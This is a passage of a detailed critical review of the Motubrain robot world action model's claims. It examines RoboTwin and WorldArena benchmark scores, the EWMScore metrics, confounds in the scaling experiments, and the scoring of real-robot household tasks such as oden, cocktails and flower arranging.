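Motubrain's own rise is less open to that objection, but it has other possible causes. Each task adds 550 demonstrations, so going from 10 tasks to 50 also increases the training data from 5,500 demonstrations to 27,500. The mix of tasks also changes. If the average covers only the tasks in training, adding Click Bell would raise it and adding Hanging Mug would lower it, even if learning one task didn't help the model with any other. A cleaner test would measure success on the same ten tasks while adding others to the training set.

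The *Motubrain* report concludes that adding tasks helps more than adding demonstrations of the same tasks, because the curve for tasks is steeper. But the curves' horizontal axes are in different units, tasks and recordings, so the slopes aren't directly comparable. Comparing, say, 5,000 demonstrations spread across ten tasks with 5,000 spread across 50 would be more convincing.

For the second curve, the team made the number of training steps proportional to the amount of data, with 50,000 steps for the full set. A model with a tenth of the data would get only 5,000 steps. Motubrain's advantage when data is scarce could therefore mean that it needs fewer demonstrations, or just that it learns in fewer steps.

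### Where Motubrain stands now

Motubrain's scores are still higher than those of every model in the comparison that Wang and colleagues published in September 2026, which leaves Motubrain out. Here are the strongest models they list, with Motubrain added:

| Model | Type | Clean | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motubrain | WAM | 95.8% | 96.1% |
| ABot-M0.5 | WAM | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | VLA | 93.7% | 94.0% |
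| LingBot-VA 2.0 | WAM | 93.8% | 93.4% |
| OpenWAM-α | WAM | 93.7% | 93.5% |
| ImageWAM | WAM | 93.2% | 93.6% |
| Galaxea G0.5 | VLA | 93.7% | 92.8% |

Motubrain's lead has narrowed to about two points. Scores are also nearing the maximum, and small differences in how groups train their models could change much of the ranking. ABot-M0, an older model, scores 81% and 80% in the *Motubrain* report but 86% and 85% in *OpenWAM*.

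The Motubrain Team describes its model as the only one "on the leaderboard" to exceed 95% in randomized scenes. The comparison supports that figure, but Motubrain trained on 25,000 randomized demonstrations, while the official protocol, as Hugging Face describes it, allows training only on clean ones. The report gives no result under the official rules, which make the randomized test far harder.

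### Does predicting video explain the lead over VLAs?

In April, world action models as a group seemed to do better than VLAs. The best VLA in the team's comparison scored about 88%, while three world action models from other groups scored around 90% or higher. The team concludes that learning to act "benefits substantially from being trained together with predictive world modeling".

None of its experiments tests this. All five versions of Motubrain predict video, and the rival VLAs differ from it in their starting weights, size, data and much else. Two VLAs have since reached about 93% or 94%, so a model doesn't need to predict video to score highly on RoboTwin. Predicting video could still make a high score easier to reach. Qwen-RobotManip, for instance, had more pre-training data than OpenWAM-α, which scores about the same.

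The best evidence comes from experiments that change one part of a model and keep the rest the same. On RoboTwin, these mostly favor video. Fast-WAM lost 8 points when its developers removed video prediction from training. Wang and colleagues found that it also matters how the two streams connect:

| What the tokens can draw on | Average success on RoboTwin |
|---|---|
| Neither stream draws on the other | 87.4% |
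| Video tokens draw on action tokens | 87.6% |
| Action tokens draw on video tokens | 92.4% |
| Both | 92.2% |

All four versions learned to predict video, but the benefit of about five points appeared only when the action tokens could use what the video stream had computed. That fits Motubrain's asymmetric attention, which keeps this connection. After robot pre-training, however, Wang and colleagues got better results with both connections, so Motubrain may be slightly less accurate in exchange for speed.

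The same study provides a test of ShengShu's move from two stages to one. A version that generated the video first and then inferred the actions scored 88.0%, compared with 92.4% for joint prediction. This supports Zhu's argument against separate modules, though not conclusively. In the Fast-WAM experiments, generating the video first was slightly better than generating video and actions together.

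Jiang and colleagues built their model, ReWAM, without a video generator. It uses DINO, a network trained on still images, and learns to predict how DINO's description of the scene will change. Its first version scored about 71% after one pass through the data, but adjusting the features and how the model learned from them raised this to about 90%. With five passes, ReWAM reached 93.6% in both kinds of scene, above LingBot-VA and Fast-WAM. A model can therefore score well without generated video or a video generator's knowledge. But ReWAM still learns to predict the future, so its results don't show that prediction is unnecessary.

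Tang and colleagues found less support for video in their RoboCasa-GR1 results, where training on actions alone worked best for the 24 familiar tabletop tasks with a simulated humanoid. They used LDA-1B, a model that predicts image features, while Fast-WAM starts from a video generator. A network that can already generate video may lose more when its training no longer includes video.

The results change when the test scenes differ from the training data. Tang and colleagues' gain of about 3 points from video prediction on LIBERO-Plus rose to 13 points when the camera had moved, but there was no gain when the robot started in a different position or the objects were laid out differently. Video prediction also reduced errors on recordings of real robots performing tasks the model hadn't trained on, though the share of predicted movements close to the recorded ones rose only slightly, from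 49.9% to 51.8%.

The researchers then tested directly whether a robot uses the future it predicts, by altering the predicted video while finished models were choosing actions. Adding noise changed the planned actions by less than 1% and barely affected success rates. Swapping the order of the two predicted moments lowered success rates by 6 to 11 points on RoboCasa-GR1 and by 24 to 32 points on LIBERO-Plus.

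For a robot pouring a drink, this would mean that the predicted video can blur the rim of the glass, as long as it shows the bottle reaching the glass before tilting. The finding is some of the clearest evidence that predicted video influences a robot's actions. It also suggests that Motubrain can stop denoising the video early, at least when the order of events is clear by then.

Comparisons between complete models have produced less clear results. *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?* (2026) tested existing models under changed conditions. According to Tang and colleagues' summary, world action models generally coped better with visual noise, lighting changes and new layouts, but were vulnerable to geometric changes and slower to run.

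Individual models don't follow that pattern neatly. *Faster-WAM* (2026) collects these results for LIBERO-Plus from earlier papers:

| Change to the scene | π0.5 (VLA) | X-VLA (VLA) | LingBot-VA (WAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 75.4% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Robot's starting position | 77.5% | 89.7% | 83.0% |
| Lighting | 96.9% | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| Visual noise | 89.7% | 62.7% | 64.4% |
| Average over all seven kinds | 85.7% | 71.4% | 69.5% |

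The two VLAs differ from each other about as much as either differs from the world action model. π0.5 is clearly ahead on average but well behind LingBot-VA on RoboTwin.

Wang and colleagues draw the sharper conclusion that world action models fit familiar conditions better, while VLAs generalize better to new ones. Their cleanest comparison is between Fast-WAM and StarVLA, neither of which had robot pre-training. Fast-WAM scored higher on RoboTwin with the full training set (91.9% to 88.3%), but StarVLA scored higher on LIBERO-Plus (74.1% to 51.5%). Tang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in their experiments, where video prediction hurt performance in familiar scenes and helped in changed ones.

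The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Tang and colleagues changed the training objective of one model, so their result isolates the effect of video prediction. Fast-WAM and StarVLA also start from different networks, one trained on video and the other on captioned pictures, so comparing them doesn't isolate that effect. Fast-WAM's problem is more likely to come from generating no future video at run time, since restoring the video helped on changed scenes in experiments by Zhou and colleagues. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors build up when a model predicts far into the future, but that can't be the cause here because Fast-WAM generates no such video.

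Training data seems to matter more than the type of model. OpenWAM-α scored 69.2% on LIBERO-Plus, which uses a one-armed robot, and 33.8% when the camera had moved. ABot-M0.5 predicts video in a similar way but trained on far more varied recordings of one-armed robots, and reached 83.4%, close to π0.5's score. Motubrain's robot pre-training used only two-armed robots, so it could have the same weakness as OpenWAM-α.

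Success rates may also miss some differences between the two types of model. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that, in simulation, world action models often made more progress toward the target object and disturbed other objects less. Their internal features also contained more information about the future. These are associations, so they could come from the models' training data rather than from predicting video.

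Measuring how much video contributes to Motubrain would require training another version of the model without the video error in the loss. Testing both versions on changed scenes would be even more informative, because rankings on familiar tasks predict robustness poorly. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the best score on ordinary LIBERO fell to 73.9% under changed conditions, while one that had ranked below several others came first with 85.3%. Changes to the camera and the robot caused the most failures.

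RoboTwin 2.0-Plus is a suitable test for two-armed robots. It makes the same seven kinds of change as LIBERO-Plus, including changes to the camera and the robot's starting position, which RoboTwin's own five kinds of randomization don't cover. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that LingBot-VA scored 92.1% on this test in the original scenes. It averaged 71.6% across the seven kinds of change and scored 28.9% and 36.2% on the two hardest. Motubrain's score of 96% could drop similarly under these changes.

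## Predicting video: the WorldArena results

Motubrain's other headline result, 63.77 on WorldArena, measures how well it predicts video. The scenes again come from RoboTwin 2.0. A model receives the first frame of a recording and either a written instruction or the robot's recorded actions, then generates a video of what happens next. *WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark with results for 14 models, using 2,500 recordings of the 50 tasks, 2,000 for training and 500 for testing. One of the paper's authors is a Jun Zhu of Tsinghua University. ShengShu's founder has the same name and university, but the paper doesn't say whether they are the same person.

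WorldArena tests the quality of a model's videos separately from its usefulness for controlling a robot. The only WorldArena result in the *Motubrain* report is EWMScore, which covers just the videos.

### Sixteen metrics and one average

EWMScore combines 16 metrics in six groups. Each runs from 0 to 1:

| Group | Metric | What raises the score | Motubrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | Image quality | sharp frames without noise | 0.446 |
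| | Aesthetic quality | pleasing light and color | 0.398 |
| | JEPA similarity | features like those of the real videos | 0.967 |
| Motion quality | Dynamic degree | fast movement in the most active 5% of pixels | 0.515 |
| | Flow score | more movement across the whole picture | 0.491 |
| | Motion smoothness | frames that fit between their neighbors, with extra credit for movement | 0.857 |
| Content consistency | Subject consistency | objects that keep their appearance | 0.824 |
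| | Background consistency | a stable scene | 0.902 |
| | Photometric consistency | pixels that keep their color as they move | 0.057 |
| Physics adherence | Interaction quality | believable contact between gripper and object | 0.717 |
| | Trajectory accuracy | an arm that follows its real path | 0.479 |
| 3D accuracy | Depth accuracy | the same depths as in the real video | 0.899 |
| | Perspectivity | believable perspective and shadows | 0.929 |
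| Controllability | Instruction following | the right action on the right object | 0.807 |
| | Semantic alignment | a description that matches the real video's | 0.894 |
| | Action following | different videos for different instructions | 0.020 |

Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, scores interaction quality, perspectivity and instruction following from 1 to 5. The other metrics use formulas, often applied to the output of another network.

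Five metrics need rescaling before they fit between 0 and 1: flow score, motion smoothness, photometric consistency, trajectory accuracy and depth accuracy. Shang and colleagues took the 1st and 99th percentiles of the results from eight models as the lower and upper limits, then calculated

score = (raw value − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

Raw values beyond the limits become 0 or 1, and the depth accuracy scale is reversed because its raw value is an error. The flow score's raw value is the average distance that pixels move from one frame to the next, with limits of 0.05 and 8.94, so Motubrain's score of 0.491 corresponds to about 4.4 pixels.

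Before rounding, Motubrain's 16 values add up to 10.2028, so

EWMScore = 100 × 10.2028 / 16 = 63.77

This average weights every metric equally, but some vary much more between models and so affect the ranking more. Among the six models in the Motubrain Team's detailed comparison, semantic alignment varies by 0.06 and the flow score by 0.41.

Motubrain's 63.77 is much closer to the practical maximum than it sounds, because even real recordings can score far below 100. *CtrlWAM* (2026) scored real recordings from RoboTwin at 66.92 on a 15-metric version of EWMScore. If the missing metric is action following, Motubrain's equivalent score would be 67.9. The test videos and their resolution differ, so this doesn't mean that Motubrain's videos are better than real ones.

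### What Motubrain and its rivals received

The Motubrain Team tuned the model at high resolution on what it calls "the entire 2,500-trajectory release". It entered the model in world model mode, which predicts video from given actions. The team also used classifier-free guidance, which runs the network with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

Shang and colleagues' 2,500 recordings included the 500 test videos, so if the release is the same set, Motubrain trained on the test videos. That seems unlikely, because Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlowWAM*, describe official scoring as a remote submission, for which entrants don't have the real videos. The organizers may have released 2,500 recordings for training and kept a separate test set, but the *Motubrain* report doesn't make this clear.

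Veo 3.1, from Google, and Wan 2.6, from Alibaba, almost certainly had no such tuning, because Shang and colleagues tuned every model whose training code was available, and these two are closed commercial products. Chen and colleagues list both as receiving only text, so they had to generate the arm's motion without being given its path. Their low trajectory accuracy scores, 0.11 and 0.12, are therefore unsurprising.

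The Motubrain Team highlights Motubrain's lead of about four points over Wan 2.6. The model gains 4.6 points, more than the whole lead, from three metrics that compare a prediction with real recordings: JEPA similarity, trajectory accuracy and depth accuracy. Tuning on RoboTwin and access to the actions should help with all three.

Experiments on other models suggest how large that help can be. Chen and colleagues changed only the input to a video generator, which scored 49.31 with text and 54.18 with numerical actions on their own test videos. The model in *CtrlWAM* went from 44.88 with text and no tuning to 58.70 after tuning. Motubrain's lead over Wan 2.6 therefore shows that a specialized model with more information beats a general one, a useful but not very surprising result.

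GigaWorld-1, Ctrl-World and FlowWAM are fairer comparisons because they all receive some form of the robot's actions. ABot-PhysWorld, which Alibaba's mapping company Amap developed for robots, came within 1.2 points of Motubrain, which is impressive because its entry used only text.

### Where the lead comes from

On the leaderboard in the *Motubrain* report, Motubrain is first of 18 models, FlowWAM second with 63.71, ABot-PhysWorld third with 62.63 and GigaWorld-1 fourth with 62.34. The three motion metrics account for more than Motubrain's whole lead over each of them. Here is the difference in EWMScore points:

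| Motubrain compared with | Three motion metrics | Other 13 metrics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowWAM | +3.98 | −3.92 | +0.06 |
| ABot-PhysWorld | +2.58 | −1.44 | +1.14 |
| GigaWorld-1 | +4.30 | −2.87 | +1.43 |

Without the motion metrics, Motubrain would be fourth, almost level with Veo 3.1. The flow score alone contributes more to Motubrain's overall score than its lead over ABot-PhysWorld or GigaWorld-1.

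This matters because the motion metrics mostly reward the amount of movement, not its realism. The flow score rises when more pixels move farther, regardless of what happened in the real recording. Motion smoothness measures how well a frame fits between its neighbors, multiplied by a factor that grows with movement. A video in which the arm sweeps the bottle quickly toward the glass could outscore one that shows the slow tilt the robot actually made.

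Rewarding movement makes sense because video generators can produce nearly still videos, which look very consistent but are useless for predicting what a robot will do. WorldArena also lowers the consistency scores of videos with too little movement. But it could penalize still videos without giving higher and higher scores to those that already move enough.

Motubrain's 0.057 for photometric consistency may have the same cause as its high motion scores. To calculate this metric, software estimates how each pixel moves, shifts the picture forward and back again, and measures how far the result is from the original. Large movements are harder to estimate, so they should produce larger errors. The six models in the team's comparison follow this pattern closely:

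| Model | Flow score | Photometric consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Motubrain | 0.491 | 0.057 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.336 | 0.129 |
| ABot-PhysWorld | 0.292 | 0.205 |
| Wan 2.6 | 0.220 | 0.346 |
| GigaWorld-1 | 0.186 | 0.281 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.083 | 0.375 |

Motubrain has the worst photometric consistency score of the six. The low score could still reflect real flaws, such as a bottle that changes color as it moves, because the metric can't separate them from the effect of fast movement.

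Frame rate may also have affected the scores. Motubrain generates 5 frames per second, while Chen and colleagues describe WorldArena's videos as 121 frames at 24 per second. The *Motubrain* report doesn't explain how the team converted one to the other. If the team submitted fewer frames for the same movement, pixels would travel farther between frames, which would raise the motion scores and lower photometric consistency.

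Wan 2.6's scores changed in a way that fits this explanation. In Shang and colleagues' February paper, its flow score was 0.453 and its photometric consistency 0.190. By the time of the *Motubrain* report in April, they were 0.220 and 0.346, with almost the same image quality. Calculated from the published limits, the average movement between frames halved from 4.1 pixels to 2.0, as it would if the same videos had twice as many frames. The February motion scores would have put Wan 2.6 ahead of Motubrain in that group.

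Motubrain's overall lead over FlowWAM was also very small, at 0.06 points. If Motubrain had scored just over 0.01 lower on any one metric, FlowWAM would have been ahead. Averaging the six groups equally instead of the 16 metrics would also put FlowWAM ahead, 65.8 to 65.1. The *FlowWAM* paper claims the best overall EWMScore too, in a table that leaves out Motubrain. It's reasonable to call Motubrain one of the strongest models on the April leaderboard, but its lead is too small to show that it predicts video better than FlowWAM.

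### Why action following is so low

A score of 0.020 for action following sounds alarming for a model whose job is to predict the results of actions. But the name is misleading. WorldArena starts with one image, creates three different instructions and has the model generate a video for each. It then turns each video into a list of numbers with CLIP, a network that describes the content of pictures, and calculates

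action following = average of (1 − similarity) over all pairs of videos

The metric measures only how much the videos differ. It doesn't check whether any of them shows the requested action.

CLIP will rate three videos of the same robot at the same table as similar even if the robot lifts the bottle in one and pushes it in another. All six models in the team's detailed comparison score under 0.10, with Wan 2.6 the highest at 0.099. On the full leaderboard, only the text version of NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2.5 reaches 0.10, by a narrow margin.

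The same Cosmos model had the highest action following score in Shang and colleagues' original results, 0.142, but the second-lowest instruction following score, 0.266. Its videos differed from one another but didn't follow the instructions. Ctrl-World had the best trajectory accuracy but an action following score of only 0.021.

So Motubrain's low score is weak evidence that it ignores instructions or actions. Its trajectory accuracy of 0.479 is more informative because that metric compares the arm's path with the real one. Motubrain scores far higher on it than the text-driven models, but lower than FlowWAM (0.643), GigaWorld-1 (0.543) and, slightly, Ctrl-World (0.482).

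### Good-looking predictions and useful ones

Shang and colleagues tested how useful world models are in three roles. As a data engine, a world model generates videos, an added network infers the actions in them, and π0.5 learns from 25 of these synthetic recordings. As an action planner, the world model and the added network control the simulated robot directly. As a policy evaluator, the world model replaces the simulator while another model controls the robot, and the researchers check whether the success rates match those from the simulator.

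These are the results for adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell, in that order, with the EWMScores from April:

| Model | EWMScore | Success as data engine | Success as planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesserAct | 54.62 | 1% / 35% | 1% / 35% |
| WoW | 54.42 | 45% / 71% | 20% / 21% |
| Vidar | 51.92 | 13% / 53% | 2% / 19% |
| Wan 2.2 | 51.71 | 15% / 41% | 12% / 20% |
| RoboMaster | 50.35 | 7% / 68% | 8% / 20% |
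| Genie Envisioner | 41.37 | 7% / 21% | 10% / 20% |

With real recordings, π0.5 reached 77% and 66%. None of the world models came close as a planner. Genie Envisioner did slightly better on average than Vidar, ShengShu's earlier system, although its EWMScore was more than ten points lower.

In the policy evaluator test, Ctrl-World's success rates tracked the simulator's well, and Cosmos-Predict 2.5's did so less well. Both models gave success rates that were too high, perhaps because they had been trained mainly on recordings of successful attempts.

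Across models, EWMScore had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, 0.600 with success as a data engine and only 0.360 with success as a planner. The last correlation is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.9 if it was calculated from the six models in the planning test. All six scored below 55 in April, so the correlation is also weak evidence about models above 60. A high EWMScore therefore doesn't establish that a model is useful for control.

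The Motubrain Team cites the correlation of 0.36 and says its model "helps bridge this gap" because it has the top EWMScore and also averages about 96% on RoboTwin. This argument is weaker than it seems, because some models can do well on both tests even when the scores are only weakly correlated. One such model doesn't show that better-looking video leads to better control.

The two results also come from different versions of Motubrain. The team tuned one version on 27,500 demonstrations to control the robot. Its attention stops the video from using information about the actions. The WorldArena version trained on 2,500 recordings and has to use the actions to predict their effects. Nobody has published an EWMScore for the version that controls the robot, or a success rate for the version that generated the videos.

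The results show that the same pretrained model can be a good starting point for both video prediction and robot control, which is an achievement. FlowWAM also does well at both, with similar scores, including about 92.5% on RoboTwin. To show that Motubrain's video predictions are useful for control, the team could have entered it in WorldArena's planning test or checked whether it fails more often when its predictions are wrong.

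Chen and colleagues ran the second kind of check on FlowWAM, which predicts how pixels will move and infers the robot's actions from that movement. Across the 50 RoboTwin tasks, larger errors in the predicted movement were associated with lower success, with a correlation of −0.81. Task difficulty may explain some of this correlation, since a hard task can be difficult both to predict and to perform.

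In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of prediction more directly. An action network given the real future images for the bottle task succeeded 66% of the time, compared with 32% without future images and 33% with the real images in the wrong order. Accurate predictions can therefore help a robot a lot if they show events in the right order, which fits what Tang and colleagues found when they swapped predicted moments. EWMScore could easily miss this kind of usefulness because it gives trajectory accuracy the same weight as pleasing colors.

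Jin and colleagues also tested world models on a real two-armed robot, with ten trials for each result. GigaWorld failed every trial of pouring water and wiping a table. Vidar did best at pouring, with 40% success as a data engine and 30% as a planner, though it ranked only 14th of 18 on the April leaderboard. Ten trials are too few to rank the models reliably, but the results make it hard to treat EWMScore as a guide to real pouring. Success in RoboTwin was also only weakly related to success on the real robot.

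World models were more useful as training environments. Training π0.5 inside Ctrl-World's predictions raised its success rate at clicking the bell in the simulator from 43.75% to 69.53%. Training in the simulator itself raised it to 87.30%. Motubrain does not appear in the paper's tables of task success.

### The leaderboard after April

WorldArena became the basis of a competition at CVPR 2026 in June. CVPR's *1st Workshop on Video World Models* divided the competition into two tracks, one for video quality and one for usefulness in robot tasks.

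GE-Sim 2.0, from the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, won the challenge, according to AgiBot's *GE-Sim 2.0* page on Hugging Face. It has only 2 billion parameters and predicts video from a robot's actions. *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) describes two additions that make the model more useful for practice. One estimates the robot's joint angles, which a policy may need as input, and the other checks whether the task succeeded.

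The paper also says GE-Sim 2.0 ranks first on the public WorldArena leaderboard. It lists Ctrl-World, ABot and Veo among the models GE-Sim 2.0 beat, but not Motubrain. If Motubrain's entry was still on the leaderboard, GE-Sim 2.0 must have beaten its score of 63.77, and Motubrain held first place for about a month.

The usefulness track had different leaders. The website BestHub reported in May that DeepCybo's Z-WM was ahead by 30.5 points. On 5 June, ETown Times' *Beijing's Embodied World Model for Humanoid Robots Tops Industrial Data Engine Leaderboard* (2026) reported that a 1.3-billion-parameter version of WoW, from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, had "temporarily" taken first place. WoW was ranked on producing training data that improves other robot models, so its result isn't comparable with Motubrain's EWMScore. In April, WoW was 11th on the video leaderboard, more than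 nine points behind Motubrain.

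## Household tasks on real robots

The Motubrain Team also tested the April model on physical robots in homes. The team scored three tasks over 22 trials: serving oden (a Japanese dish of dumplings and other pieces in broth) with a drink, mixing a cocktail, and arranging flowers in a vase.

### A hundred demonstrations per task

For each task, the team trained the model on 100 recordings of a robot successfully completing the whole task. The recordings had no labels marking where one step ended and the next began. During a trial, the robot received its instruction only at the start, then worked from its camera images for up to two or three minutes.

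Many robot systems split a job like this between several programs. A vision-language model might break "mix a cocktail" into steps, pass them one at a time to a faster network that controls the arms, and keep a list of the steps already done. Motubrain had no separate planner or memory, so it had to infer from the images whether the milk was already in the glass. The team presumably used the autoregressive mode, which keeps earlier images as context.

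Recording a hundred demonstrations is manageable. If each takes about as long as one of the robot's own runs, a person could record 100 cocktail demonstrations in three and a half hours and 100 oden demonstrations in less than an hour.

Every task in the tests had its own training recordings, which is hard to reconcile with ShengShu Technology's claim that training "each skill one by one is no longer required". At 100 recordings per chore, ten chores might need 1,000, unless learning one chore makes the next one easier. The team measured that kind of benefit only in simulation.

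Each task has a maximum score of 100, divided almost equally among its steps. A step earns full credit if the robot succeeds on the first try, 80% after one retry, 50% after two and nothing after three or more. These are the results in the *Motubrain* report:

| Task | Trials | Steps | Average duration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making oden | 5 | 7 | 33 s | 98.54 |
| Mixing cocktails | 7 | 15 | 124 s | 97.34 |
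| Arranging flowers | 10 | 10 | 138 s | 83.30 |

The trials for each task were consecutive, so the team couldn't pick out the best runs from a longer series.

ShengShu calls the steps atomic actions, and they are fairly large. Pouring a drink counts as three: picking up the bottle, pouring, and putting the bottle down. The cocktail task has 15, including a final return to the starting position, although the press release gives a maximum of 10.

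### What the scores hide

In the 12 oden and cocktail trials, the robot never needed a second try to pick up a bottle, glass or spoon. It lost points mostly while pouring or setting the finished drink on a tray.

The only imperfect step in the oden task was pouring, which earned 12.83 of 14.29 points, or about 90%. With five trials, the closest match is one trial with two retries and four with none:

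(1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.90

Four of the five oden trials apparently went perfectly. That is a good result, but with so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Judging by the scores, at most five of the seven cocktail trials were perfect.

Flowers were much harder. Each of the ten steps is worth ten points and there were ten trials, so a step's score is simply the sum of its credits. The robot put three stems in the vase, one after another:

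| Stem | Picking it up | Putting it in the vase |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| Second | 7.3 | 8.0 |
| Third | 5.6 | 5.8 |

Picking up the third stem, the fifth step of the task, earned only 5.6 points across the ten trials. A first-try success earns one point, and the other possible scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0. At most four trials can therefore have been free of retries throughout, because five first-try successes on this step would leave 0.6 points, which no combination of the other scores adds up to.

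The scores don't reveal how often the robot finished the job. Here are two ways to reach 5.6:

- Two trials needed one retry and eight needed two: 2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.5 = 5.6.
- Four trials succeeded at once, two needed one retry and four earned nothing: 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.6.

In the first case, the robot always picked up the stem within three tries. In the second, it needed at least four tries or never managed it in four of the ten trials. The same ambiguity affects the other steps. A total of 83.30 could mean that the robot completed every step within three tries in all ten trials, or that in every trial at least one step took more tries or failed. The team doesn't give success rates for complete tasks, which would matter more to a buyer.

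The falling scores came from trouble with the stems rather than from small errors building up over the two-minute task. After the third stem, the robot still had to pick up a watering can, spray the flowers, put the can down and move the vase, and it earned 39 of 40 points for those four steps. The stems are thin and irregular, and a failed attempt may leave one lying at a worse angle. Getting a stem into the vase scored no lower than picking it up, so the narrow opening was probably not the main difficulty.

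### Trying again after a mistake

ShengShu's best-known example of adaptability is the robot that scooped again when its ladle came up empty. That retry must have happened outside the five scored trials, because the scooping step earned full marks in all of them. ShengShu hasn't said how many times the ladle came up empty or how often the robot detected this.

The flower scores are better evidence that the robot can recover. A total such as 5.6 requires some credits of 0.8, and 7.3 requires at least one 0.8 and one 0.5. The same reasoning applied to all ten steps shows that the robot recovered from a failure at least nine times in the ten trials. The team describes these as the robot's own corrections. For example, when a stem missed the vase, the robot used new camera images to adjust and try again.

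All 100 training recordings showed successful runs, so the robot didn't learn to retry from them. It might have learned to in earlier training, since first-person video of people using their hands probably includes plenty of fumbles, and recordings from other robots might too. ShengShu hasn't published enough about that data to rule this out.

ShengShu attributes the repeated scoop to the model's ability to forecast how a scene will change, but there is a simpler explanation. An empty ladle above a pot looks much the same after a failed scoop as before the first one, and in the demonstrations the next movement from there was to lower the ladle. A controller that keeps choosing its actions from new images could therefore scoop again without forecasting anything or detecting that it had failed.

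This explanation works less well if the team used the autoregressive mode. The network would then also have images of the failed scoop as context, a sequence that never occurred in its 100 demonstrations. A weaker model might carry on to the bowl with an empty ladle. The team could have tested whether forecasting helped by running the same network in VLA mode and counting the recoveries. *Motus* made that comparison in simulation, but nobody has published one for Motubrain's retries.

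### New robots, new vases and a missing baseline

The team makes several broader claims about the real-world tests, with very different amounts of evidence:

| Claim | Published evidence | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Completes long household tasks | scores from 22 trials | none |
| Adapts to a new robot with 50 to 100 demonstrations | demonstrations, with no results by robot | none |
| Retries without retry data | flower scores; the ladle example has no count | none |
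| Handles unseen flowers and vases | one success rate, "above 80%" | unnamed VLA, no score |
| Succeeds more often than VLAs | a statement, with no figures | unnamed |
| Tidies a sofa and a sink | demonstrations only | none |

The first of these claims is the best supported, and it also supports part of the second. A model that can mix a cocktail after 100 demonstrations has clearly adapted to its robot. The team says it confirmed this on several humanoids, but the three score tables don't identify or compare the robots. All the scored tasks used 100 demonstrations, so there are no scores for the lower figure of 50. The team also didn't test a version on these tasks that had the same demonstrations but no robot pre-training. On RoboTwin, the version without that pre-training came within five points of the full model.

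The team trained the model in one room with one type of flower and one type of vase, then moved the robot to another home and gave it four new combinations of flowers and vases. The team reported a success rate above 80%. It says a VLA usually has to train on at least three types of object of different shapes and sizes before it can handle a fourth reasonably well.

If that holds up, it would save a lot of work, since nobody can record demonstrations with every vase. It would also be the best real-world evidence that Motubrain learned something general about shape from video. But the team doesn't say how many trials it ran or what counted as a success. If success means putting all three stems in the vase, the rate must allow for retries, because the robot rarely got through the scored flower task without retrying. If it means putting in one stem, 80% is much less impressive. The team also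 tested only four combinations, and the hardest of them might be quite similar to the vase in training.

The team gives even less evidence for its claim that Motubrain has a "significantly higher success rate" than VLAs on the long flower task. It doesn't name a VLA or give a rate. π0.5 and Motus, which both appear in its RoboTwin scaling curves, would have been suitable comparisons. Motus's average scores on real robots were well below all three of Motubrain's, but the tasks and scoring were different.

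In its reading notes on *Motubrain*, OpenMOSS calls the real-robot scores strong but points out that the Motubrain team devised its own scoring and ran no other model under the same conditions. It asks for full task definitions, the evaluation scripts, complete examples of failures and results from more environments. It also lists missing details, such as the limits on the robots' movements, how they stop safely and how the team decided that a step had failed. That last detail affects the scores directly, because if a stem slips in the gripper and the robot tightens its hold, one observer might count a retry and another might not.

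In the oden task, the robot pours with its right hand while scooping with its left, which is why the seven steps take only 33 seconds. The team says the left arm keeps scooping if a person fills the glass before the robot has finished pouring. This robustness is useful because a network that learned the two movements as one fixed routine might stop or go wrong when one of them became unnecessary. The five scored trials show that the arms can work at the same time, but the team gives only an example of the robot handling the interruption and doesn't say how often it did so.

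### Who uses Motubrain

The only evidence of commercial use is ShengShu's statement that unnamed robotics companies are using Motubrain in "active robot training programs". This could equally mean that a robot maker is collecting demonstrations in a test apartment or that robots are working for paying customers. ShengShu hasn't published figures for hours of operation or failures.

The team's technical report is more cautious than the release. Its topics for future work include longer tasks in which the robot moves around, a better sense of touch, and busier environments with people in them. It also suggests adding explicit memory and a way for the model to estimate its own uncertainty. A robot that carries drinks around a family kitchen would need most of these.

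Astribot, one of the three named partners, has also continued to develop its own model, and launched Lumo-2 on 15 July 2026, eleven weeks after ShengShu announced Motubrain. Wang Rui (2026), in *星尘智能发布业界首个家庭隐式世界动作模型Lumo-2*, reports that Astribot showed Lumo-2 doing 22 household jobs, including mixing drinks, ironing, packing a suitcase and tying a bow on a gift box. Lumo-2 is also a world action model of a kind, but to save computation it predicts the future in a compact internal form instead of as video. Astribot says Lumo-2 beat π0.5 and Fast-WAM at picking up and placing objects. Wang doesn't mention a comparison with Motubrain.

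The partnership may still be active, since Leiphone reported in November that Astribot's S1 was one of two robots that Motubrain 2.0 supported. But Astribot has a competing model of its own, so the partnership is weak evidence that robot makers have come to depend on Motubrain.

ShengShu has disclosed little compared with Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. Ai2 (2026) says a laboratory at Stanford's medical school has tried MolmoAct 2, Ai2's robot model, in gene-editing experiments, where it moves samples between stations and operates benchtop equipment. The pilot is small, with only one laboratory, but Ai2 reports where it took place and what the robot did.

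Ai2 also hired an outside company, Cortex AI, to compare MolmoAct 2 with four other models, including π0.5, on eight difficult two-armed tasks. MolmoAct 2 came first in seven. The test wasn't entirely disinterested, because Ai2 paid for it and announced the result. ShengShu has published no similar outside test of the April model. The closest substitute is the real-robot test in *WorldArena 2.0*, which used Vidar.

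### Code and weights

Outsiders could settle many of these questions if they could run Motubrain. According to the OpenMOSS notes on the second version of the technical report, dated 1 May 2026, there was no official code or model to download. A later version of the report lists a GitHub page, but the link alone doesn't establish that ShengShu has released the weights, and without them nobody else can repeat the household tests. Even with the weights, a laboratory would need the same type of robot or its own demonstrations.

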